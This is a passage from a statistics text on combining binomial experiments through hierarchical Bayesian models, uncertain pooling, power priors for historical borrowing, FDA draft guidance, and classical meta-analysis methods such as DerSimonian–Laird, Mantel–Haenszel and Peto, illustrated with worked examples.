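The case study also shows how much uncertainty an analyst ignores by fixing a player's success probability at a single value. If Clemente's is fixed at 0.32, the predicted number of hits in his remaining 367 at-bats has a standard deviation of 8.9. Including the uncertainty about that probability raises the standard deviation to 21. Fixing the success probability is a worse shortcut than ordinary empirical Bayes, which fixes only α and β and still gives each player's success probability a distribution.

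### Normally distributed log-odds

The beta distribution is convenient, but hierarchical models can use others. The main alternative, the binomial-normal model, keeps the binomial distribution for the counts and gives the log-odds of success a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ:

log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) ~ Normal(μ, τ)

Here τ measures heterogeneity. If τ is 0, all the experiments share one success probability, and larger values mean that their probabilities differ more. The estimates have no simple formula, so the analyst needs a computer. But the model can easily include predictors, such as a patient's age or a player's past record, because their effects add to the log-odds. Converting μ back to a probability gives the median success probability across experiments, which is usually close to the mean but not equal to it.

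In Stan's case study, the baseball estimates range from 0.24 to 0.29 with this model and from 0.22 to 0.32 with the beta-binomial model. Both the shape of the distribution and the choice of prior contribute to the difference. The beta-binomial model's prior for α + β puts half its weight below 1.6, which amounts to expecting very large differences between players. Stan's developers describe this prior as the textbook's, but the textbook's prior falls more slowly as α + β grows and so allows more shrinkage.

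Stan also scored the models by the logarithm of the probability that they gave to the players' hits in the rest of the season:

| Model | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| No pooling | −97.2 |
| Complete pooling | −74.7 |
| Partial pooling, beta-binomial | −74.3 |
| Partial pooling, log-odds | −71.6 |

Ignoring the other players is clearly the worst choice. The advantage of partial over complete pooling is small by comparison, because these players' abilities differ little relative to the luck involved in 45 at-bats. These results come from only one data set, so they are weak evidence for choosing the log-odds model in general.

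The log-odds model extends naturally to trials that compare two groups. Write cᵢ for the log-odds of the event in the control group of trial i, and dᵢ for the log odds ratio:

- control group: log-odds = cᵢ
- treated group: log-odds = cᵢ + dᵢ
- dᵢ ~ Normal(μ, τ)

Now μ is the average treatment effect, and τ measures how much the effect varies between trials. The control groups can have very different rates, because only the effects need to be exchangeable. For example, a fall from 0.5 to 0.2 in one trial and a fall from 0.8 to 0.5 in another have the same odds ratio, so they count as the same effect.

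A simpler version, described in Stan's *Meta-analysis*, replaces the counts in each trial with a log odds ratio and its standard error, and treats the estimate as normally distributed around the true effect. This fails when a group has no events or only events, because the log odds ratio is then infinite. In *Empirical Prior Distributions for Bayesian Meta-Analyses of Binary and Time to Event Outcomes*, Bartoš, Otte and colleagues (2023) found at least one zero count in 22.7% of the meta-analyses of yes/no outcomes in Cochrane's database. They use the binomial model for the counts, which handles zeros without adjustment. In their version, the treated group's log-odds are dᵢ/2 above the midpoint between the two groups, and the control group's are dᵢ/2 below it.

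### Why the prior on heterogeneity matters with few experiments

Each experiment provides, at best, one observation of how much success probabilities vary. For experiments A to E, the data favour α + β = 5 over α + β = 50 by only about 1.6 to 1. An analyst who initially considers 50 four times as likely as 5 will still consider it 2.6 times as likely after seeing the data. The choice between these two values changes the estimate for D from 0.15 to 0.34. Running more trials in E, however many, would not settle the choice, because they would only add information about E's own success probability.

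Gelman (2015) writes that he is no longer happy with noninformative priors, having changed his mind since the early 1990s, when he helped write the textbook with the rat example. With few groups, a flat prior leaves large amounts of variation between them plausible, so the estimates may shrink too little and stay noisy. He also thinks that analysts usually know something about the likely variation, and that including even a vague statement of it is better than nothing.

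Past meta-analyses are one source of such knowledge. Bartoš and colleagues downloaded the data from Cochrane's reviews, which gave them 97,500 comparisons of yes/no outcomes with 484,128 individual trial results. They split the reviews into two halves, fitted candidate priors to one half and tested the candidates' predictions on the other. They then refitted the best kinds of prior to the whole database. For log odds ratios, they recommend:

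- for the average effect μ, a Student t-distribution centred on 0, with scale 0.58 and 4 degrees of freedom
- for the heterogeneity τ, an inverse-gamma distribution with shape 1.77 and scale 0.55

The first prior gives an even chance that the average odds ratio is between about 0.65 and 1.54. The second has a median of about 0.38. At that median, a trial whose effect is one standard deviation above average has an odds ratio about 1.5 times the average. They also provide priors for separate medical fields, and the prior for the average effect is six times as wide in oral health as in heart disease.

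Their example, from a review of honey as a treatment for coughs in children, shows how much such priors can change the results. Two trials counted how many children became nervous, sleepless or hyperactive. These effects occurred in 5 of 35 and 2 of 40 children who took honey, and in none of the 39 and 40 who had no treatment. The original classical analysis gave an odds ratio of 9.40, with a 95% interval from 1.16 to 76.20. With the priors for acute respiratory infections, and assuming that there is an effect, the estimate fell to 4.25, with an interval from 0.80 to 18.20. The Bayes factor in favour of an effect was only 2.64.

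The estimate of 4.25 seems more believable than 9.40, since few treatments change the odds of an outcome ninefold. But two trials provide almost no information about heterogeneity. The posterior for τ has a mean of 0.73 and a 95% interval from 0.10 to 3.13, while the prior alone has a mean of 0.67 and an interval from about 0.09 to 3.0. It would be misleading to report this posterior as a finding about honey, because it mostly reflects the earlier trials on respiratory infections that the prior is based on.

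Bartoš and colleagues also tested whether hierarchical models are necessary. For each of 21,779 comparisons with at least three trials, they evaluated four models that differ in whether the average effect is zero and whether the effect varies between trials. They gave each model a prior probability of 0.25.

| Model | Share of comparisons where it had the most support | Average posterior probability |
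|---|---|---|
| No average effect, no heterogeneity | 40% | 0.22 |
| Average effect, no heterogeneity | 24% | 0.25 |
| No average effect, heterogeneity | 13% | 0.22 |
| Average effect and heterogeneity | 23% | 0.31 |

The simplest model is the best supported in more comparisons than any other, but the most complex model has the highest average probability. This is possible because the simplest model often has only slightly more support than the others when the data are too sparse to show much, and far less when there is a clear effect. It had the least support in 9,599 comparisons. The evidence favoured heterogeneity in only 39% of comparisons, which goes against the common belief that analysts should always assume it. But many of these comparisons have few trials, so a result favouring equal effects is often weak evidence for them.

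Bartoš and colleagues average the results of all four models, weighted by the models' posterior probabilities, instead of choosing one. This seems sensible when there are only three or four trials, too few to show which model is best. They left out near-zero estimates of τ when fitting their prior for it, so the prior describes heterogeneity where it exists and works best alongside models without heterogeneity.

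These priors are for treatment effects in medical trials and do not apply to experiments A to E, which have only one group each. Success rates usually vary more between hospitals than odds ratios do, because patients differ in how ill they are to begin with. An analyst of single-group experiments needs a prior based on similar experiments, or at least needs to check how much the answer changes under several reasonable priors.

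## Deciding which experiments to combine and how much weight each gets

The hierarchical models described so far assume that all the success probabilities come from one distribution, which works badly when the experiments fall into distinct groups. Suppose three experiments have success probabilities of 0.1 and three others have 0.6. The beta distribution with the same mean and variance as these six values has a mean of 0.35, which is not close to any of them, and an α + β of only 2.6. If one of the experiments in the low group has 1 success in 10 trials, its estimate is 0.15, which is shifted towards the high group. The gap between the groups also increases the variance, so the model gives this experiment's own rate 79% of the weight, and the two experiments that resemble it have little effect on its estimate.

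Cahoy and Sedransk (2022), in *Combining Data from Surveys and Related Sources*, object to the single hierarchy for this reason. They became interested in the problem because three sources gave very different estimates of how many adults in Florida's counties lacked health insurance. They point out that a model designed to tolerate outliers doesn't help much. It can avoid pulling one odd survey's estimate toward the others, but it still has only one centre, so it can't describe two groups of surveys.

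### Averaging over partitions

In 1992, Donald Malec and Joseph Sedransk proposed an alternative called uncertain pooling, which uses the data to judge which experiments to combine. Evans and Sedransk refined it in *Combining data from experiments that may be similar* (2001) and applied it to six trials of aspirin after a heart attack.

A partition divides the experiments into subsets that don't overlap. Three experiments have five partitions: all together, all separate, and three ways of setting one apart from the other two. For each partition, the analyst makes estimates that share information only within subsets, and calculates the partition's probability given the data. The analyst then averages the estimates across partitions, using those probabilities as weights.

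The method takes an estimate yᵢ from each experiment, usually the log-odds if the data are counts, and its squared standard error Vᵢ. Within a subset, the true values vary around a common mean with standard deviation δ. For a given partition and a given δ, the estimate for experiment i is

λᵢ × yᵢ + (1 − λᵢ) × subset mean, where λᵢ = δ²/(δ² + Vᵢ)

This is the usual compromise between an experiment's own result and a mean, except that the mean covers only the experiments in the same subset. If the partition puts all the experiments in one subset, the model is an ordinary hierarchical one.

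If all partitions are equally probable beforehand and δ is the same in every subset, the posterior probability of a partition for a given δ is proportional to

exp(−d/2) × exp(−Q/2)

Here d is the number of subsets, and Q is the sum of (yᵢ − subset mean)²/(δ² + Vᵢ) over all the experiments. Splitting a subset never raises Q, so without the first factor the partition with every experiment on its own would always have the highest probability. With that factor, an extra subset raises the probability only if it lowers Q by more than 1. This penalty is mild, because even if all the experiments in a subset have the same mean, an arbitrary split into two lowers Q by more than 1 about 32% of the time. Since δ is unknown, the analyst averages over its possible values too.

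The number of partitions, called the Bell number, grows quickly. It is 52 for five experiments, 203 for six, 877 for seven and 678,570 for eleven.

### The five experiments

A simpler version works with counts and assumes that all experiments in a subset have exactly the same success probability, which gets a flat prior. A subset with s successes in m trials contributes a factor of 1/[(m + 1) × C(m, s)], and the product of these factors over all subsets measures how well the partition fits. For two experiments, there are only two partitions, and comparing them gives the same Bayes factor as the earlier test for a single success probability.

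The table gives the posterior probabilities of five of the 52 partitions of experiments A to E under two priors. The first prior treats all 52 partitions as equally probable. The second gives each possible number of subsets, from one to five, a probability of 1/5 and divides it equally among the partitions with that many subsets.

| Partition | Equal prior for each partition | Equal prior for each number of subsets |
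|---|---|---|
| A and C; B and E; D | 13% | 6% |
| A, C and D; B and E | 9% | 8% |
| A and D; B and E; C | 8% | 4% |
| All separate | 2% | 28% |
| All together | 0.2% | 2% |

If every partition has equal prior probability, the most probable partition has a posterior probability of only 13%, so an analyst who used it alone would ignore most of the uncertainty. It is more informative to add up the probabilities of all the partitions that put two given experiments in the same subset. This gives 50% for B and E but only 2% for D and E. Averaged over the partitions, the estimate for D is 0.17, lower than the 0.25 from the rough hierarchical analysis, because E now has almost no influence on it.

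Changing the prior raises the probability that all five experiments are separate, from 2% to 28%, but lowers the estimate for D only from 0.17 to 0.15.

Negrín-Hernández, Martel-Escobar and Vázquez-Polo (2021), in *Bayesian Meta-Analysis for Binary Data and Prior Distribution on Models*, found the same pattern in four small studies of white blood cell transfusions for infections. Among treated patients, 1 of 16, 2 of 17, 0 of 13 and 7 of 17 died. With equal prior probabilities for all 15 partitions, the most probable partition separated the last study from the other three, at 19%. With equal prior probabilities for each number of subsets, the most probable partition kept all four studies separate, at 37%. A third prior, based on the Poisson distribution and favouring few subsets, gave a probability of 21% to keeping all four separate and 18% to combining them all. But the estimated overall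 death rate stayed between 0.159 and 0.164 under all three priors.

They also simulated data from known partitions. When three experiments with 10 trials each all had a success probability of 0.5, they recovered the right partition more than 95% of the time with the Poisson prior. When one of the three had a success probability of 0.2 instead, the same prior led them to group all three together in more than 85% of simulations. With a prior that gave each number of subsets equal probability, they never recovered the right partition. A prior that gave each partition equal probability did best, but they still recovered the right one less than half the time. Ten trials per experiment are evidently too few to identify the groups, so the prior strongly affects which partition is chosen.

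Negrín-Hernández and colleagues recommend choosing the prior according to which kind of partition seems probable, which is sensible if the analyst decides before seeing the results. For the transfusion studies, however, they call the prior that gives each partition equal probability the best choice because it detects that the last study differs from the others. This judges a prior by whether it gives the expected answer, which defeats the purpose of using a formal method.

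### Infections without symptoms

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several reviews combined studies of the proportion of infected people who had no symptoms. In *Bayesian inference for asymptomatic COVID-19 infection rates* (2022), Cahoy and Sedransk reanalysed four sets of these studies to find out whether combining them was justified.

| Studies | Number | Range of rates | Probability of a single subset | 95% interval for the overall rate |
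|---|---|---|---|---|
| From one early review | 5 | 0.22 to 0.78 | 4 in a million | 0.09 to 0.91 |
| Of children | 11 | 0.11 to 0.57 | 15 in a trillion | 0.15 to 0.45 |
| Six of the studies of children | 6 | 0.13 to 0.57 | 3 in a million | 0.07 to 0.72 |
| Of people found by screening | 7 | 0.17 to 0.50 | not reported | not reported |

Cahoy and Sedransk conclude that the rates come from more than one source in every set except the screening studies. When they simulated data for the screening studies from a single-source model, 40% of the simulated data sets were at least as scattered as the real one. They picked the six studies of children from the eleven to show what happens when groups are far apart, so those six are not independent evidence.

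They give the number of partitions of five studies as 37, but it is 52: 1 with one subset, 15 with two, 25 with three, 10 with four and 1 with five. The error has no effect if it is only a misprint. If their calculation omitted 15 partitions, including them would further lower the probability of a single subset, so the conclusion about the five studies would stand.

The tiny probabilities don't rule out a single broad distribution, though. Rates from 0.22 to 0.78 correspond to log-odds from about −1.3 to 1.3, and a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 could easily produce them. Uncertain pooling favors several narrow subsets partly because it penalizes an extra subset so little. In a version with binomial counts and beta distributions, Cahoy and Sedransk also kept α + β between 100 and 1,000. The success probabilities within a subset then have a standard deviation of at most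 0.05, so a "single source" means nearly equal rates. It is much easier to reject nearly equal rates than to show that there are distinct groups.

The eleven studies of children fall more clearly into groups. Six have rates from 0.11 to 0.20, four have rates from 0.50 to 0.57, and only one, at 0.28, lies between them. Cahoy and Sedransk suggest separate meta-analyses for the groups of six and four unless other evidence explains the difference. They found that neither the number of cases nor the percentage of males helped explain it. Length of follow-up might matter, because a study that stops too early counts people as symptom-free when they are about to fall ill.

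Cahoy and Sedransk compared uncertain pooling with a Dirichlet process mixture, which doesn't require a list of partitions. We can picture this model as placing the experiments in clusters one at a time. Each experiment joins an existing cluster with probability proportional to the number of experiments already in it, or starts a new cluster with probability proportional to a constant M. All experiments in a cluster have the same true value.

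The choice of M matters a lot when there are few experiments. With five experiments, the prior probability that they all belong to one cluster is 68% if M is 0.2 but only 0.8% if M is 5. Five studies are too few to determine which value is right, so Cahoy and Sedransk tried several. For the five studies in the early review, M = 0.2 produced two tight groups of estimates, at 0.25 to 0.29 and 0.66 to 0.74. With M = 5, the estimates were close to those from uncertain pooling. Cahoy and Sedransk prefer uncertain pooling because it needs fewer settings, but giving every partition the same prior probability is also a choice, and it makes the prior probability that all five experiments belong to one subset only 2%.

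A study's estimate can depend heavily on the model. In one study, 4 of 13 people were symptom-free, a raw rate of 0.31. Uncertain pooling raises the estimate to 0.34, while the version with binomial counts lowers it to 0.27. Thirteen people are too few to tell which group the study belongs to, and its 95% interval under uncertain pooling runs from 0.14 to 0.64.

### Giving an old experiment a fixed weight

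Often only one experiment is of direct interest, and statisticians use older data to supplement it, which they call borrowing. The older data may come from a previous trial of the same drug, or from patients who received the standard treatment in the past. Borrowing can make a new trial much smaller. In an example from *Bayesian sample size determination using robust commensurate priors with interpretable discrepancy weights* (2024), a new trial needs 204 patients with the most cautious of four priors based on earlier trials, but 112 with the most optimistic.

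The power prior is the simplest way to borrow less than everything. It raises the likelihood of the old data to a power w between 0 and 1. If the old experiment had y₀ successes in n₀ trials, its likelihood is proportional to p^y₀ × (1 − p)^(n₀ − y₀), and raising this to the power w multiplies both exponents by w:

p^(w × y₀) × (1 − p)^(w × (n₀ − y₀))

This is the likelihood for w × y₀ successes and w × (n₀ − y₀) failures, so each old trial counts as a fraction w of a new one. Starting from a Beta(a, b) prior and adding y successes in n new trials gives the posterior

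Beta(a + w × y₀ + y, b + w × (n₀ − y₀) + n − y)

Setting w = 1 pools the old and new data completely, and with w = 0 the old data have no effect. Suppose A (2 successes in 10 trials) is the new experiment, E (33 in 60) is the old one, and the initial prior is flat.

| Weight on each trial in E | Posterior for A | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(3, 9) | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | Beta(6.3, 11.7) | 0.35 | 0.11 |
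| 0.5 | Beta(19.5, 22.5) | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| 1 | Beta(36, 36) | 0.50 | 0.06 |

Even a weight of 0.1 on E moves the mean substantially, because E had six times as many trials as A. The standard deviation falls as the weight rises, even though the observed rates, 0.20 and 0.55, are far apart. A fixed weight does not depend on whether the experiments agree, so it can make a poor estimate look precise.

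The analyst can instead choose the weight that makes the new data most probable, which is a form of empirical Bayes. With A as the new experiment, the weight is 0 if E is the old experiment and 1 if C (12 in 40) is. The method treats these weights as certain, although A has only 10 trials.

*Power Priors Based on Multiple Historical Studies for Binary Outcomes* (2017) compares how much information several such methods borrow from a set of old studies. Empirical Bayes with all the old studies pooled borrows only when the new rate is close to the pooled rate. Methods that put a prior on the weights borrow over a wider range, but still borrow a little when the old and new data are far apart. A hierarchical model borrows considerably less than the others when the data agree.

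### When old data make an estimate less precise

A company and its regulator can disagree about how much weight to use. In *A closer look at combining data among a small number of binomial experiments*, Malec (2001) argues that a hierarchical model offers a relatively objective way to set the weight, because it then depends on the data. He found that simple mixtures of a few beta distributions worked as well as models that need much more computation. He also showed that combining data can, counterintuitively, reduce precision.

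A mixture of two beta distributions shows how this happens. Suppose that, before seeing the results of the new experiment A, there is a 50% chance that it shares one success probability with the old experiment E and a 50% chance that the two are unrelated. The prior for A's success probability is then half Beta(34, 28), which is what E alone suggests, and half flat. A's 2 successes in 10 trials are three times as probable under the flat half, so the probability that A and E share a success probability falls to 25%. The posterior for A is therefore 25% Beta(36, 36), centred on 0.50, and 75% Beta(3, 9), centred on 0.25.

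The variance of a mixture is the average variance of its components plus the variance of their means. Here, the average variance is 0.0117, less than the variance of 0.0144 from A alone. But the variance of the means, which arises because we don't know which component is right, adds 0.75 × 0.25 × (0.50 − 0.25)², which is also 0.0117. The total is 0.0234, well above 0.0144.

The table compares this with borrowing from C. Its last column gives a + b for the beta distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the posterior. This sum is a simple measure of how many trials' worth of information the posterior contains.

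| Data used to estimate A | Probability of sharing | Mean | Standard deviation | Worth in trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | – | 0.25 | 0.12 | 12 |
| A and C | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 26 |
| A and E | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 8 |

Borrowing from C's 40 trials adds the equivalent of 14 trials, while borrowing from E's 60 trials removes the equivalent of 4. This loss makes sense because if E might be relevant, its result is a reason to doubt the low rate in A. With more trials in A, the probability of sharing would approach 0 or 1 and the extra uncertainty would disappear.

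*Incorporating efficacy data from initial trials into subsequent evaluations*, a paper on vaccines against respiratory syncytial virus, showed the same effect in a simulation. When the new vaccine was 90% effective, better than the historical data suggested, using those data made the intervals wider in small samples. After 2,000 to 3,000 participants, the estimates hardly depended on the historical data.

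Effective sample sizes, which are counts of equivalent trials or patients, make different methods comparable. However, *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) notes that effective sample size has several competing definitions for mixture priors. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) points out that a low figure, meaning little borrowing, may occur because the old and new data conflict or because the model itself limits the influence of old data.

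In a trial of tocilizumab for a disease that hardens the skin, the conclusion depended on how historical controls were used. *Bayesian Methods Incorporating Baseline Covariates for Borrowing Historical Control Data* reports that the new trial alone showed a benefit of 1.53 points on a skin score, which was not statistically significant. Pooling its control group with historical patients raised the benefit to 2.21 points and made it significant. Two methods that adjust the amount of borrowing to the data borrowed the equivalent of about one patient, which left the original result nearly unchanged. The significant result is not very trustworthy, because the historical patients evidently differed from the new controls.

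### What the US regulator asks for

In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out its views on borrowing in a draft guidance issued for public comment, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). Its recommendations are not binding. It was still a draft in June 2026, according to Clinical Leader's *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026), and no final version had appeared by early December.

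Under the draft, companies can borrow old data but should strongly justify doing so, by showing that the data are relevant and discussing whether a trial without borrowing is feasible. They have proposed borrowing most often for children and for rare diseases, where patients are few. One precedent is Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections that the FDA approved in 2022. The main analysis of its final trial formally included data from an earlier, smaller trial.

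Much of the advice concerns which old data to use. Companies should set their selection criteria in advance, consider both favourable and unfavourable evidence, and explain why they excluded any source. The FDA prefers data on individual patients, which can be used to check how similar the old and new patients are. It also considers randomised comparisons safer to borrow than single-group results because they require fewer assumptions. These steps matter at least as much as the formula for the weight, since no formula can correct for a company borrowing only from its most successful trials.

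Borrowed data often need some discounting, according to the FDA's draft. If a trial in children borrowed adult results at full weight, the adult data alone could meet the usual standard for success, whatever the children's results. The draft describes several methods, including power priors, mixture priors and hierarchical models, but requires none of them. It notes that methods that borrow less when the data disagree often perform better than fixed weights but have more settings to justify. Companies should report the effective sample size of the prior across the plausible range of results, and simulate what would happen if the old and new data conflicted.

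Regulators normally allow a trial of an ineffective drug at most a 2.5% chance of success, and borrowing from favourable trials typically raises this chance. In the draft, the FDA advises against using the increase to measure how much a trial borrows. It argues that the calculation assumes the drug has no effect, while the prior rests on evidence that it has one. If the company and the FDA agree that the prior summarises the existing evidence accurately, they can replace the 2.5% limit with a threshold for the posterior probability that the drug works, where a probability of 0.98 would mean a 2% chance that it doesn't.

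This is consistent Bayesian reasoning, but the 2% is only as reliable as the prior. The draft therefore still calls for simulations in which the drug has no effect in the new patients, and for results under several other reasonable priors.

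## Classical meta-analysis of proportions and the combination of p-values

Classical meta-analysis estimates an average success probability and the variation around it without giving either a prior. The analyst usually reduces each experiment to an estimate and a standard error, then takes a weighted average of the estimates. Other classical methods combine the p-values from several significance tests to test a hypothesis rather than estimate a probability.

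### The standard calculation

Analysts usually work with log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a normal distribution better than probabilities do. With y successes in n trials, the estimated log-odds are log(y/(n − y)), and their approximate variance (the square of the standard error) is

1/y + 1/(n − y)

Experiment C has 12 successes and 28 failures, so its log-odds are −0.85 and its variance is 1/12 + 1/28 = 0.119. Both formulas are undefined for D, which has no successes. The usual remedy is a continuity correction, which adds 0.5 to both the success and failure counts. D then has log-odds of log(0.5/8.5) = −2.83 and a variance of 2.12.

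The inverse-variance method gives each experiment a weight w equal to 1 divided by its variance. Under the common-effect model, which assumes that all five experiments share one success probability, the weighted average is −0.29, or 0.43 as a probability. Its standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total weight, which is 0.18. The 95% confidence interval is 0.34 to 0.52, calculated by a procedure that should capture the true value in 95% of repeated uses.

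Cochran's Q tests whether the experiments agree well enough for this model. If Lᵢ is the log-odds of experiment i, then

Q = Σ wᵢ × (Lᵢ − weighted average)²

If all the experiments share one success probability, Q should be close to its degrees of freedom, which is the number of experiments minus one. Here Q is 11.2 on 4 degrees of freedom, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about 2.4% of the time. I² is the excess of Q over its degrees of freedom, as a share of Q, which here is (11.2 − 4)/11.2, or 64%. It estimates how much of the variability in the estimates comes from heterogeneity.

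The random-effects model allows the true log-odds to vary around a mean with variance τ². The DerSimonian–Laird method estimates τ² from the same excess. For k experiments,

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ)

which is 7.2/19.8 = 0.36. (If the result is negative, the analyst uses 0.) Adding 0.36 to every variance and recalculating the weights gives an average of −0.55, or 0.37 as a probability, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.54.

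| Experiment | Log-odds | Variance | Common-effect weight | Random-effects weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (2/10) | −1.39 | 0.625 | 5% | 13% |
| B (9/20) | −0.20 | 0.202 | 16% | 23% |
| C (12/40) | −0.85 | 0.119 | 28% | 27% |
| D (0/8) | −2.83 | 2.118 | 2% | 5% |
| E (33/60) | 0.20 | 0.067 | 49% | 31% |

I² depends on the size of the experiments as well as on how much their success probabilities differ, so a high I² can simply mean that the experiments are large. Without D, I² is 63% and τ² is 0.27. If the other four experiments had ten times as many trials and the same observed rates, I² would rise to 96%, but τ² would rise only to 0.41.

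*Beta-binomial model for meta-analysis of odds ratios* (Bakbergenuly and Kulinskaya, 2017) calls the DerSimonian–Laird method unsatisfactory and notes that Q follows its textbook distribution poorly when the success probabilities are far from 0.5. The Paule–Mandel method instead chooses the τ² that makes Q, recalculated with the random-effects weights, equal to k − 1. This gives 0.48 for the five experiments. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which corrects ordinary maximum likelihood for also estimating the mean, gives 0.32. However, all three methods give an average success probability of 0.36 or 0.37.

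### Why small experiments gain weight

Under the common-effect model, E gets nearly half of the weight because its 60 trials measure the shared success probability most precisely. Under the random-effects model, E's success probability is only one draw from a distribution, so even with unlimited trials, E's variance as an estimate of the mean could not fall below τ². Adding 0.36 to every variance makes the weights more equal because it multiplies E's variance by more than six but D's by only 1.2.

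This is reasonable if small and large experiments differ only by chance and ordinary variation. It does harm if the small ones are biased, for instance because researchers publish small studies mainly when the results are striking. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, that a random-effects analysis makes this bias worse.

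Trials of intravenous magnesium after a heart attack show how much a pooled estimate can depend on the weights given to each trial. *Methods for meta-analysis and meta-regression of binomial data* (2024) reanalysed these trials and found a common-effect odds ratio for death of 0.99 (interval 0.94 to 1.05), which suggests no benefit, but a random-effects odds ratio of 0.79 (0.68 to 0.92). Two large trials with 89% of the patients had a combined odds ratio of 1.05, while the other trials had one of 0.59.

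The reanalysis interprets this as two groups of patients, one of which benefits, and notes that the two large trials used high doses and clot-dissolving drugs. That interpretation is possible, but selective publication of small trials would produce the same pattern. In either case, 0.79 describes neither group of trials, so it is a poor basis for treatment decisions.

### Intervals for the average and for a new experiment

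The interval from 0.22 to 0.54 treats τ² as if it were known exactly, although it comes from only five experiments. The Hartung–Knapp method, which Sidik and Jonkman also proposed, makes two changes. It estimates the variance of the average from the observed scatter of the results:

variance = Σ wᵢ(Lᵢ − average)² / [(k − 1) × Σwᵢ]

where the weights are now the random-effects ones. It also replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with one from a t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. For the five experiments, the standard error rises from 0.36 to 0.39 and the multiplier to 2.78. The interval for the average success probability becomes 0.16 to 0.63.

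With two studies the multiplier is 12.71, which can make the interval too wide to be useful. Deeks and colleagues give an example with three studies that all show a clear benefit. The Hartung–Knapp interval includes both large benefit and large harm, while the standard interval includes only benefit. They think the Hartung–Knapp interval is probably too wide and the standard interval probably too narrow. When the estimate of τ² is zero, the Hartung–Knapp interval can instead be too narrow.

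Both of these intervals are for the average. A prediction interval is for the true success probability in a new experiment of the same kind, so it has to include the variation between experiments:

average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error of the average and t is the same multiplier of 2.78. For a sixth experiment, this gives an interval from 0.08 to 0.80. The corresponding range from the Beta(4, 6) distribution in the hierarchical analysis was 0.14 to 0.70, but that treated the distribution as known.

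The prediction interval relies heavily on the assumption that the true log-odds follow a normal distribution, which nobody can check with five experiments.

### Trials with two groups

For trials that compare treated and untreated people, the same calculation works with log odds ratios in place of log-odds. When events are few, the weights are unreliable because they depend on poorly estimated standard errors.

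The Mantel–Haenszel method avoids estimating them. Suppose that in each trial a treated people have the event and b don't, that c people in the control group have it and d don't, and that N is the total. The combined odds ratio is

Σ(a × d/N) / Σ(b × c/N)

A trial with one empty cell can still contribute to one of the sums, so the method needs a correction only when the same cell is empty in every trial. This happened in the two trials of honey for coughs. Side effects occurred in 5 of 35 and 2 of 40 treated children but in none of the 39 and 40 controls. The upper sum is 5 × 39/74 + 2 × 40/80 = 3.64, but the lower sum is 0, so the odds ratio is infinite. Adding one half to every cell gives 9.40, the figure from the original classical analysis, which is finite only because of this correction.

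The Peto method compares the number of events in the treated group with the number expected if treatment made no difference. In the first honey trial, the treated group had 35 of the 74 children, so we would expect 35/74 of the 5 events, or 2.36. In the second we would expect 1 of the 2 events. The observed counts exceed these by a total of 3.64. With m events in a trial and groups of n₁ and n₂ people, chance allocation gives the number of events in the treated group a variance of

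n₁ × n₂ × m × (N − m) / [N² × (N − 1)]

These variances add up to 1.67. Dividing 3.64 by 1.67 gives a log odds ratio of 2.17, which is an odds ratio of 8.8 with an interval from 1.9 to 40.

The Peto method needs no correction here, but its approximation is good only when the true odds ratio is fairly close to 1 and the groups are of similar size. With an estimate of 8.8, the approximation may be poor.

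Both methods assume a common effect. Bakbergenuly and Kulinskaya tried to adapt the Mantel–Haenszel method to success probabilities that vary between trials, but found the result very biased and recommend against it.

### Where the normal approximation fails

The two-stage method treats each estimate as normally distributed with a known variance. For D, which had 0 successes in 8 trials, the corrected log-odds and their standard error give an interval from 0.003 to 0.50, while the exact binomial interval runs from 0 to 0.37.

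The size of the correction is also arbitrary. Adding 0.1 instead of 0.5 moves D's log-odds from −2.83 to −4.39 and reduces its weight, which raises the random-effects average from 0.37 to 0.39. Dropping D raises it to 0.40, but that would discard an experiment because of its result.

In two-group trials, corrections can create an apparent effect. If nobody has the event among 100 treated people and 300 controls, adding one half to each cell produces an odds ratio of about 3. Deeks and colleagues point out that the correction biases the estimate in one direction when the groups are unequal, and usually moves it towards no difference when they are equal. They describe an alternative that makes each group's correction proportional to the reciprocal of the other group's size.

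Standard practice is to exclude trials with no events in either group from analyses of odds ratios, because they don't indicate which group has the higher risk. *Methods for meta-analysis and meta-regression of binomial data* argues that such trials still contain information and can change a conclusion.

Small samples cause a less visible bias, because an experiment's estimated variance, and therefore its weight, depends on its observed rate. With 10 trials, 5 successes give a weight of 2.5 and 1 success gives a weight of 0.9. If the true success probability is 0.2, experiments that happen to have more successes than expected therefore get more weight than those with fewer. As more of these experiments are added, their weighted average, with the usual correction for zeros, approaches 0.23 instead of 0.20. This bias partly explains why the common-effect estimate for A to E is 0.43 when the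 pooled rate is 0.41.

In *Seriously misleading results using inverse of Freeman-Tukey double arcsine transformation*, Schwarzer, Chemaitelly and colleagues (2019) compared several methods on five studies of hepatitis C in Nepal, with sample sizes from 29 to more than 200,000 people.

| Method | Infections per 1,000, common-effect | Infections per 1,000, random-effects |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1.96 | 4.27 |
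| Arcsine | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| Double arcsine | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Binomial mixed model | 1.95 | 1.95 |

The random-effects estimate from log-odds is more than twice the others because of the two smallest studies, each of which found a single infection. In one of them, 1 of 29 people was infected. The normal approximation gives an interval that starts at 4.8 per 1,000, so the study seems inconsistent with an overall rate of 2 per 1,000. The exact binomial interval starts at 0.9 per 1,000 and includes that rate. The false conflict inflates τ², which gives the two small studies more weight.

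The arcsine scale avoids the dependence of the variance on the observed rate. It converts each rate r to arcsin(√r), which has a variance of about 1/(4n) whatever the success probability, and it is defined even when the rate is 0. The double arcsine, introduced by Freeman and Tukey, is an average of two such values and keeps the variance slightly more constant:

½ × [arcsin √(y/(n + 1)) + arcsin √((y + 1)/(n + 1))]

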